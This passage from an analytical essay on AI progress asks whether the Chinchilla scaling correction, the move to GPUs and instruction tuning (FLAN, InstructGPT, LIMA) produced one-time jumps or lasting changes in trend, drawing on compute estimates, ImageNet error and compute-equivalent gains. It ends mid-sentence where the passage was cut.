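Ho, Denain and colleagues also searched for a break directly. Their best fit puts one in April 2024, when growth at the frontier rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units of capability a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 they had set for an acceleration. On simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure falsely detected one 38% of the time. The break is also two years too late to be explained by Chinchilla. Because the fit allows only one break, it couldn't have shown a second, smaller one in 2022.

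### Fourteen slow months at the frontier

Progress looks slow in one period after the correction, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8 on the ECI and GPT-4o at 128.8, a gain of 3 points in 14 months, or 2.6 a year. On the original scale, the two models score 1.60 and 1.77, a gain of 0.15 units a year. This is less than half the slope that Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted to the period before April 2024.

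There are three reasons to doubt that Chinchilla caused the slow period, even though a slowdown is what we would expect if it had brought later gains forward. The comparison starts with GPT-4, which appeared a year after the correction, so it doesn't show the pace before Chinchilla. GPT-4 was also far ahead of its rivals (Anthropic's Claude 2 scores only 1.40), and progress measured from an unusually high starting point will look slow. Finally, a difference of 3 points is about the width of Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for a single model.

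Developers had also stopped making their best models bigger. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o has around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, probably a tenth of GPT-4's size. Neither company discloses the figure. If models had kept growing as they did after GPT-3, frontier models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by then.

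By the Llama yardstick, GPT-4o's lead of 0.17 units over GPT-4 is roughly equivalent to training with 2.7 times GPT-4's compute, though the estimate ranges from 2.3 to 4.1 times depending on the model family. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, better methods alone would have delivered a factor of 3.4 over the 14 months between the two models. The whole improvement is therefore about what one would expect if efficiency had improved at its usual pace and OpenAI had not increased its training compute.

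### Training past the optimum

The Chinchilla ratio ignores the cost of running the model, which matters a great deal to a developer with millions of users. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. If T is the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NT

Minimising this total for a fixed loss changes the condition for the best split to

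αA/N^α = (1 + T/(3D)) · βB/D^β

When T is zero, this is the Chinchilla condition. When T is three times the number of training tokens, the bracket equals 2, and the developer should train a smaller model on more text, accepting a larger penalty for model size and a smaller one for data.

The corrected constants show how far this goes. Every model in this table has the same predicted loss as Chinchilla:

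| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to Chinchilla | Tokens served at which this size is cheapest overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.00 | 0.1 trillion |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 42 | 1.06 | 2 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.30 | 9 trillion |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 312 | 1.99 | 41 trillion |
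| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2 | 360 trillion |

A model half Chinchilla's size needs 30% more training compute to match it, but uses half the compute for each token served. The smaller model uses less compute overall after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens, less than twice the number Chinchilla was trained on. The extra training compute is small because loss changes little near the compute-optimal model size. By this formula, though, a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters can't match Chinchilla however much text it is trained on.

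Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter* lists what developers did. Some of the later models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the last column counts just the active ones:

| Model | Date | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| BLOOM-176B | July 2022 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 22 | 22 |
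| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 554 | 554 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 22 | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 484 |

Part of this rise comes from a change in the optimum rather than from overtraining. According to *On AI Scaling*, the best ratio for Llama 3.1-405B was 37 tokens per parameter, so Meta trained its largest model almost exactly at the optimum while giving the 70-billion-parameter version far more text per parameter. The same source puts the optimum about six times higher, around 220, for a mixture of experts that uses only 3% of its parameters at a time, which is about the share Kimi K2 uses. If the 220 refers to active parameters, Kimi K2 is overtrained by a factor of about two, rather than the 24 that a comparison with Chinchilla's ratio would suggest.

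Nearly every estimate of efficiency counts only training compute. By the corrected 2022 formula, Meta used 1.7 times as much training compute on Llama 3-70B as an optimal model with the same loss would have needed, and OpenAI used 1.64 times as much on GPT-3. (The true figure for Llama 3-70B is probably lower, since the optimal number of training tokens per parameter had risen.) GPT-3 was more than four times too large, whereas Llama 3-70B took 2.7 times less compute to run than the optimal model of about 190 billion parameters. The two look alike in a chart of training efficiency. An analyst could therefore see the field become more efficient with Chinchilla in 2022, see some models lose that gain by 2024, and wrongly conclude that progress had returned to the old trend line, when developers had only started using more training compute to get models that take less compute to run.

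### A level shift, on thin evidence

A clean test would require the date each developer adopted the new ratio, and for the leading models nobody outside the companies knows it. Even among open models the change took time. BLOOM came out four months after Chinchilla with about two tokens per parameter, and China's GLM-130B followed in August 2022 with three. Researchers also interpret the older models differently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues consider the ratios of GPT-3 and PaLM close to what Kaplan's rule recommends, although GPT-3 was only about a third of the size it recommends.

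In the same months, developers also took up instruction tuning, moved to mixtures of experts and improved their training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. There is also no single pace to compare with, because the measured rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year when measured against the recurrent networks that preceded transformers, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

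I think a level shift fits best, mostly because of how the correction works. Fixing a ratio does nothing to speed up later discoveries, which counts against a lasting rate change, and the only candidate for a faster trend came two years later. If the gain was pulled forward, the input it used up was most likely text, since balanced models consume it faster. But developers went from 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5 in two and a half years, so text did not run short in time to cause a slow spell in 2023. (Most of the largest open models then stayed between 14 and 18 trillion through July 2025, so a shortage may still have come later.)

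The measurements add little to this argument. They make a large slowdown after 2022 somewhat unlikely, and they can't distinguish a permanent lead of a few months from no lead at all. The data are too weak to support citing Chinchilla as a case where progress visibly jumped and then returned to trend.

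## Was the move to GPUs a single jump or the start of a faster trend?

The Chinchilla correction was equivalent to multiplying training compute by two or three. Around 2010, researchers who moved neural networks from ordinary processors to graphics processors (GPUs) reported speed-ups of 10 to 70 times. A change that large should be easier to find in the data. Records of training compute go back to the 1950s, so they cover the years before and after the move to GPUs.

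### Why graphics processors suit neural networks

To compute one layer of a neural network, a computer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by a large table of weights and adds up the results for each unit. The units in a layer don't depend on one another. Training runs similar multiplications backward through the network to find how each weight should change. Nearly all the work is multiplying and adding millions of numbers, which the computer can do in almost any order.

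Engineers design an ordinary processor (CPU) to finish one chain of instructions as fast as possible, so much of the chip is used to predict the next instruction and store recent data. A graphics card can calculate each pixel separately, so GPU designers filled the chip with simple arithmetic units and gave up much of the hardware for prediction and storage.

*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compared Intel's Core i7-960 CPU with Nvidia's GTX 280 graphics card. The CPU had four cores, each able to apply one instruction to four numbers at a time. The graphics card had 240 slower processing units and could read its memory at 141 gigabytes a second, against 32 for the CPU. It also switched to other work whenever one group of calculations had to wait for data.

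Moving data onto a GPU is slow. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) found that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices on a GTX 280 took about 20 milliseconds, with 0.5% of that time spent on arithmetic and the rest on transferring data. They solved this by keeping the network's weights on the GPU throughout training and sending the training examples in large batches.

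*Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) notes that the huge and competitive market for video games had driven down the price of GPUs. But they were hard to use until 2007, because programmers had to rewrite any calculation as a series of graphics operations. Nvidia then released CUDA, a programming language similar to C, and within two years researchers were reporting large speed-ups.

### The same card, from 2.8 to over 100 times faster

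Raina and his colleagues at Stanford trained networks of four sizes on a GTX 280 and on a dual-core CPU. They measured how long each took to process a million examples. Dividing their times by the number of weights shows where the speed-up came from:

| Weights in the network | CPU seconds per million weights | GPU seconds per million weights | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 843 | 65 | 12.9× |
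| 4.2 million | 712 | 44 | 16.2× |
| 36.9 million | 2,539 | 37 | 68.0× |
| 45.1 million | 2,781 | 38 | 72.6× |

Raina and colleagues explain the higher multiples by the GPU's greater efficiency on large matrices. That accounts for only part of the rise. Between the smallest network and the largest, the GPU became 1.7 times faster per weight, while the CPU became 3.3 times slower. If the CPU had kept the speed it reached on the second network, the largest multiple would have been about 19 instead of 73. The team had used a highly optimised software library for the CPU, so the weakness was not carelessness. (In another version of the abstract, Raina and colleagues give the maximum as 55.)

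Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the same model of card in Switzerland. Their best network had 12 million weights and misread 0.35% of the digits in MNIST, a standard test of handwriting recognition. The previous record was 0.39%, from a more complicated method. Training took 114.5 hours. It would have taken about half a year on a CPU, because the card ran the main training routines 40 times faster. A year later, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported a speedup of more than 50 times.

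Cireşan and colleagues do not report how many CPU cores they compared the GPU with, or how carefully they tuned the CPU program. Their computer had four cores, and they note that special instructions could make each core at most four times faster. If the baseline used one core without those instructions, perfect use of all four cores and the instructions would make it 16 times faster and cut the GPU's advantage from 40 times to 2.5. Real programs rarely get near that limit, particularly when the weights are too large for the CPU's fast memory, so the true advantage was probably between 2.5 and 40 times.

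Lee and colleagues tested what happens when programmers tune both sides. On 14 common calculations, the GTX 280 was on average 2.5 times faster than the Core i7. All three groups used the same model of card, yet their results differ enormously:

| Study | Task | CPU baseline | GPU speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | Training a fully connected network | Two cores, optimised library | 13–73× |
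| Raina and colleagues | Sparse coding (describing images with a few building blocks) | Two cores, Matlab code | 5–15× |
| Raina and colleagues | Convolution (sliding a filter over an image) | C or Matlab code | over 100× |
| Cireşan and colleagues | Training a fully connected network | Cores and tuning not reported | 40× |
| Lee and colleagues | Matrix multiplication | Four cores, tuned | 3.9× |
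| Lee and colleagues | Convolution | Four cores, tuned | 2.8× |

Lee and colleagues worked for Intel, which sells CPUs. The blogger mrb objected that they had compared a 2008 graphics card with a much newer CPU. But they also left out the time needed to move data to the card, an omission that favours the GPU. According to Computerworld's *battle lines drawn over parallel processing*, Nvidia publicised the paper's results in a blog post, and an Intel spokesman complained that Nvidia had taken a small part of the paper out of context.

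The speedup for AlexNet, the network that made GPUs standard in the field, also depends on the CPU speed used for comparison. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it in 2012 for five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known systems, estimates that the run took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations and assumes that neural network programs typically reach 17% of a CPU's peak speed. At that rate, one Core i7-960 would have needed about ten months to train AlexNet. At the speed Lee and colleagues measured for matrix multiplication, it would have needed about two months. Each graphics card therefore did the work of 28 CPUs at the first speed or 5 at the second.

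The larger number is what researchers gained in practice, since few had expertly tuned CPU programs. The smaller one is closer to what the hardware itself contributed. Both gains are limited, because a laboratory can move all its training to GPUs only once.

### ImageNet error before and after AlexNet

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which teams wrote programs to label photographs. The usual measure is top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives a best error of 28.2% for 2010, the competition's first year. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that every team mislabelled at least 25% of images in 2011, and that AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. *Epoch when the rule-based paradigm lost to the weighted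 sum paradigm* gives a slightly lower figure for AlexNet, 15.3%, and reports that a network called ResNet had reached 3.57% by 2015.

| Year | Best top-5 error | Fall in error per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | about 25% | 11% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 34% |
| 2015 (ResNet) | 3.57% | 40% |

AI Impacts checked whether AlexNet was a discontinuity, a result far ahead of the earlier trend. It found no jump of more than ten years, a demanding threshold, whether it measured the error rate directly, its logarithm or its inverse. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, the drop in error from 25% to 16.4% would have taken about 2.7 years, or 3.5 on a logarithmic scale. It took one year, so AlexNet was roughly two years early. But the earlier pace comes from only two competitions, and a small error in either figure would change this estimate a lot.

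The study used data only up to 2012, so it could not test whether the pace changed afterward. The table suggests that it did, since error fell by 34% in AlexNet's year and then by an average of 40% a year over the next three. AlexNet's gain looks like a sharp jump compared with the years before it, but it was in line with the gains that followed.

The switch to GPUs cannot directly explain the improvement after 2012, because the leading entry already ran on them that year. According to Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, one or two entries used deep learning in 2012 and almost all did a year later. Researchers kept lowering the error for at least two more years by designing better networks and training them with more compute. ImageNet cannot show how long the faster pace lasted, because ResNet's error rate was already below the 5.1% of the better of two human annotators.

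### A change of slope in training compute

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. Until 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. After 2010, it doubled about every six months.

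Training compute began to grow faster with the move to GPUs, but without a visible jump. Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable discontinuity at the transition, and their results barely changed when they moved its start from 2010 to 2012. In the interrupted time series, β₂ (the jump) is close to zero and β₃ (the change in slope) is clearly positive. A sudden fortyfold speed-up should produce the opposite pattern, but a jump could easily be hidden because researchers switched to GPUs in different years, the milestone systems vary widely in size, and only 19 of them date from before 2010. Some researchers will also have used the faster hardware to finish sooner, which leaves the operation count unchanged.

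The size of the later growth is stronger evidence against a single jump. Compute doubled every 5.7 months (the fitted rate for systems of ordinary scale) for twelve years, and by 2022 it was about 370,000 times above the pre-2010 trend line, or 18.5 doublings. A fortyfold gain from GPUs accounts for 5.3 of those doublings, less than a third. If the hardware gain was 2.5-fold, it accounts for only 1.3. The rest came from faster chips, more of them and longer runs.

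At the old pace, a fortyfold gain would have put the field 9.4 years ahead, and a 2.5-fold gain 2.3 years ahead. The new trend is faster, so the same gains equal only 2.5 years and about 8 months of progress.

### What drove the 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported far faster growth, with the compute used in the largest training runs doubling every 3.4 months since 2012 and increasing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold increase. The fastest-growing trend line ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system.

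That growth does not include the original switch from CPUs to GPUs, because AlexNet, at the start of the line, already used GPUs. OpenAI's analysis lists the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run for several systems, which makes it possible to separate the causes:

| System | Chips | Peak speed per chip (trillion operations a second) | Days of training | Compute relative to AlexNet |
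|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 1 |
| VGG | 4 | 5.1 | 15 | 18 |
| Xception | 60 | 8.5 | 30 | 880 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 5,400 |

(These figures assume that every system used a third of its chips' peak speed. OpenAI considers estimates of this type accurate to within a factor of two or three.)

The growth in training compute from AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search and Xception came more from additional chips than from faster chips or longer runs. Neural Architecture Search used 400 times as many chips as AlexNet, each 2.7 times faster, and ran for five times as long. On a logarithmic scale, the additional chips account for 70% of the growth, the longer run for 19% and the faster chips for 11%. For Xception, the additional chips account for half, and the longer run and faster chips for a quarter each.

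Researchers first had to learn to use that many chips. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 came from one to eight GPUs, because few laboratories had software for training on more. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, mostly by dividing the training examples among the chips, a method with diminishing returns. Then researchers found methods that could use many more. Neural Architecture Search, for example, trained 12,800 separate candidate networks, which a laboratory can easily spread over hundreds of chips. Researchers also began using specialised chips, such as Google's TPUs, and faster connections between chips.

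The other requirement was money. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the hardware for the largest training runs cost a few million dollars, and that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on all hardware. At constant prices, a $5 million purchase that grew tenfold each year would reach a trillion dollars in a little over five years. OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually but thought the trend could continue for several more years. Two months later, Carey (2018) called the growth rate "astoundingly fast" in *Interpreting AI compute trends* and examined what would follow if it continued.

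### When the surge ended

The trend of compute doubling every 3.4 months was already ending when OpenAI described it. Sevilla and colleagues cite a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If compute had kept doubling at that rate, it would have grown more than 400-fold between the two models.

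Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI's estimate and Lyzhov's both suffered from small samples and from treating two groups of systems as one. In their account, large companies began training a separate class of much bigger models in late 2015. A line fitted across that step looks very steep, and a line that starts after it looks nearly flat. They fitted the two groups separately:

| Systems | Years | Doubling time | Growth per year |
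|---|---|---|---|
| All milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| Ordinary-scale systems | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| Largest runs, by OpenAI's estimate | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5× |
| Large-scale systems | late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× |

On the fitted trend lines, large-scale systems used over 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones at the beginning of 2016, but only about 30 times as much by 2022. More than half of the lead, on a logarithmic scale, had disappeared. This is how a pulled-forward gain behaves. Companies raised their budgets once by a very large factor and then could not raise them at the same speed.

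The evidence for the slowdown is not conclusive. Sevilla and colleagues had only 16 to 19 large-scale systems, depending on the fit, which they initially chose by intuition. They warn that the slowdown could be noise. When they looked only at record-setting systems, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015.

Over the longer interval from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-3 in 2020, the compute used in the largest runs grew about 450,000-fold, doubling about every five months. The surge and the stall therefore average out to a rate only slightly above that of ordinary systems. Epoch AI's more recent figure for the leading developers, the roughly fourfold annual growth given in the introduction, is similar.

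Compute growth slowed sharply after the surge but stayed faster than it had been before 2010. Doubling every 3.4 months was a temporary burst above a trend that was itself about three times steeper than the old one, measured in orders of magnitude per year. The burst looks like growth that happened earlier than it otherwise would have, while the underlying trend looks like a lasting change in the growth rate.

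### Lower precision and specialised circuits

Chips also became faster at neural networks by using less precise arithmetic. Scientific programs often store each number in 64 bits, known as double precision. Using 32 bits, or single precision, halves the data to move and allows smaller circuits, so a chip of the same size can do more operations.

Lee and colleagues report that going from 64-bit (double precision) to 32-bit (single precision) numbers doubled the peak speed of the Core i7 CPU, from 51 to 102 billion operations a second, and quadrupled that of the GTX 280 GPU, from 78 to 311 billion. The effect also showed up in their tests. The GPU was 3.9 times faster than the CPU at multiplying matrices in single precision, but only 1.8 times faster in a financial simulation that needed double precision. Neural networks can use single precision, and Cireşan and colleagues set their MNIST record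 with it. Some of the gain usually credited to GPUs therefore depended on neural networks' tolerance for rounding errors.

Developers have since trained models with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, and recent chips also support 4-bit arithmetic. This gain is limited because a number cannot have less than one bit. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, going from 32 bits to 4 gives a factor of eight, and going from 4 bits to 1 could add at most another factor of four. Chip designers can get more than a doubling from each halving by devoting more of the chip to the narrower circuits, as Nvidia did in the GTX 280, but only while there is other circuitry to replace. The practical limit is likely to be above one bit, since a network needs some precision to learn from small corrections to its weights.

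Circuits built for one type of operation are also limited because they speed up only the part of a program that uses them. The GTX 280 had a unit for looking up image textures, and Lee and colleagues found that a collision-detection program that used it ran 14.9 times faster than on the CPU, compared with the average of 2.5. An image filter ran 5.7 times faster because the card had special circuits for functions such as exponentials. These functions took up about 66% of the program's running time on the CPU. Even a circuit that computed them instantly would have made the program only three times faster, since the other third would have taken as long as before. Specialised matrix units help neural network training so much because matrix multiplication is a larger share of the work, but they have the same limit. Once the multiplications are fast, the remaining time goes to moving data and other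 operations.

### Did the switch cause the faster trend?

The answer depends on what is measured. Direct comparisons of a GPU with a CPU on the same task show a one-time gain of between 3 and 70 times, depending on the baseline. Data on training compute over decades suggest a faster trend, because the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year roughly tripled and has stayed high since. ImageNet error also suggests a faster trend, though over only a few years.

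The usual way to reconcile the two views is that GPUs made neural networks good enough to attract investment, which then made compute grow faster for years after the switch was complete. There is decent evidence for the claim about investment. Most of the growth after AlexNet came from buying more chips and running them for longer, and Sevilla and colleagues attribute the large-scale systems to the bigger training budgets of large corporations. OpenAI likewise thought that researchers' willingness to spend had partly limited growth before 2012.

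It is harder to show that the switch to GPUs was necessary. In the year of AlexNet, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. Google was already spending heavily on larger networks without GPUs. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* calls using many machines "scaling out" and using GPUs "scaling up", and treats them as alternative routes to bigger models. Without GPUs, the companies with the largest computing clusters might have started the same race a few years later or at greater cost. University groups like those of Krizhevsky and Cireşan, which could afford a couple of GPUs but not a thousand machines, would probably have contributed much less.

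The stall also shows that the years after a surge can mislead forecasters. A forecaster in 2017 who expected compute to return to its two-year doubling would have predicted growth by a factor of about 2.4 by the release of GPT-3. The actual factor was 1.5, so the forecast would have looked good, even a little high. It would have failed later, when the leading developers went back to increasing their training compute about fourfold a year.

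## What did instruction tuning gain, and did the gain run out?

A pretrained language model continues text. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or write more questions like it, since web pages contain both. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Google and OpenAI showed that a little further training on instructions makes a model far more likely to do what the user asked. Instruction tuning added a new kind of data and used very little compute, whereas Chinchilla corrected the ratio of model size to training data and GPUs supplied faster hardware. By one measure, instruction tuning improved models more than a 3,900-fold increase in pretraining compute would have, but that figure is easy to misinterpret.

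### Exam questions and customer requests

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, built their training set at Google from datasets that researchers already had:

1. They collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve types of task, such as translation and reading comprehension.
2. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that phrase the task as an instruction, for example a request to translate a sentence into French.
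3. They trained LaMDA-PT, a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters, on a mixture of these examples for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens.
4. They repeated the training with one type of task left out each time, and tested the model on the type it had not seen.

Instruction tuning FLAN took about 246 million tokens, while its pretraining corpus contained 2.49 trillion. With its best prompt templates, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. It still beat GPT-3 on 10 when GPT-3 had a few examples in its prompt.

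Instruction tuning did little for tasks that resembled pretraining, such as finishing a sentence. FLAN beat its untuned version on only three of seven such tasks. Tuning improved performance on unseen tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it in those with 8 billion or fewer, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

OpenAI started from what its customers typed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors:

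1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. The first model then answered 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to get higher scores.

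The reward model gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Its estimate of the probability that a contractor prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Reinforcement learning then maximises

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

where π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability under the model from step 1. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that model. Without it, training could drift toward odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

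Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). Fine-tuning it to imitate answers written by contractors took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% as much, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is 135 times larger.

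The kind of data mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from the FLAN collection. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to that model 78% of the time, and it did slightly worse than a model trained only on the 13,000 demonstrations. Public datasets tend to cover tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

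### From no gain to 3,900-fold

Davidson and colleagues converted published results for InstructGPT and other post-training methods into compute-equivalent gains (CEGs). Their estimates include:

| Method | CEG | Training cost relative to pretraining | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | none | 5–50× |
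| Chain-of-thought prompting | about 9 on two mathematics tests, less on others | none | up to 10× |
| Toolformer (training to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | 1× |
| Verification (a second model picks the best of 100 solutions) | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Orca (training on a stronger model's explanations) | about 10 | 2.5% | 1× |
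| InstructGPT | over 3,900 on human preference, over 130 on three benchmarks, none on many others | 0.31% | 1× |

OpenAI's figures for training InstructGPT add up to about 1.8% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The lower estimate counts only the text of the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning episodes, and leaves out the pretraining text that OpenAI mixed in.

The figure of 3,900 is the product of two lower bounds. Training on demonstrations raised GPT-3's win rate more than making the model 30 times larger did, and reinforcement learning then raised it more than making the model 130 times larger did. These bounds reflect the range of model sizes OpenAI had trained, so the real multiples could be higher. But multiplying them assumes that the second gain is as large after the first as it would be alone, and Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined methods usually give less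 than the product.

The calculation leaves out a third step, prompting. A well-chosen prompt had already improved GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Multiplying by that factor as well would bring the total above 500,000, a figure that reflects how the gain is measured more than how well the method works.

These multiples compare model sizes. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, so most of them were far from the best ratio of text to parameters, but this doesn't affect the comparison much. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, an optimally trained model would need about 134 times as much compute to match the loss of the largest GPT-3 as to match the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which is almost exactly the ratio of their sizes.

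### Why a preference multiple is a different quantity

Suppose a test score rises by s points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and a new method adds Δ points. The method's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is then 10^(Δ/s). If the method adds 30 points, the CEG is about 32 when s is 20, 1,000 when s is 10 and a million when s is 5. A large CEG can therefore mean that the method helps a lot or that extra compute helps very little.

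Extra compute does little to make people prefer a model's answers. It makes GPT-3 better at continuing text, which is often not what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a French request for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, a prompt they picked to illustrate the difference. InstructGPT wrote the story. GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas, and a larger GPT-3 would have produced better ideas rather than the story.

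Preference is also what the reinforcement learning stage optimised, so Davidson and colleagues call the 3,900 figure overly optimistic. They found little or no improvement on many standard benchmarks. InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on translation and two reading-comprehension tests, even after OpenAI mixed pretraining text into its training.

TruthfulQA, one of the three benchmarks behind the figure of 130, is doubtful too. It tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues report that their main 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on it than the untuned GPT-3 of the same size. If Davidson and colleagues used that version, tuning cannot explain why it beat the largest GPT-3, and GPT-3 must have done worse on this test as it grew.

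When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations, the loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first of 16 passes through the data, but human ratings kept improving. A multiple based on loss would therefore count the later passes as harmful. Chinchilla's twofold gain over Gopher was based on loss, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the 3,900-fold gain from instruction tuning, which was based on human preference.

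Contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a good prompt. If the reward model's formula also describes the contractors' choices, these rates correspond to score differences of 1.73 and 0.90. The prompt closed almost half the gap without changing GPT-3's weights, so much of the ability was probably already in GPT-3.

### Does tuning teach abilities or bring them out?

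*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stronger version of this claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, the gain from tuning would be limited to the difference between what a pretrained model does by default and what it can do. Developers could close that gap once for each model, and any further improvement would have to come from pretraining.

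Earlier projects such as Google's Flan-PaLM, a larger successor to FLAN, had used millions of examples. Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by training LLaMA-65B on 1,000 examples, which they wrote themselves or carefully selected from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. These contained about 750,000 tokens, so even ten passes through them equal about 0.0005% of the model's pretraining text.

People rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

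In a separate test with 7-billion-parameter models, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold and saw no improvement, but more varied questions and better answers did help. Adding 30 sample conversations to LIMA's training raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%.

This evidence is limited because it rests on ratings of the answers by people or ChatGPT. A model that has learned to sound helpful could get high ratings without being any better at mathematics. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* criticizes LIMA for its lack of benchmark tests.

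*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that the performance of Llama and Mistral models in mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning followed a power law in the number of tuning examples, much as loss does in pretraining. Style levelled off after as few as 100 examples while reasoning kept improving, according to the summary of their work in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026). This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found, because they measured something close to style. Under a power law, performance doesn't level off, but each further improvement of the same size takes more new examples than the last.

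Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines it as whatever a model can do after developers retrain only its final layer. That was not enough for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to restrict the definition to one layer. They ask how much information anyone has to add to a model:

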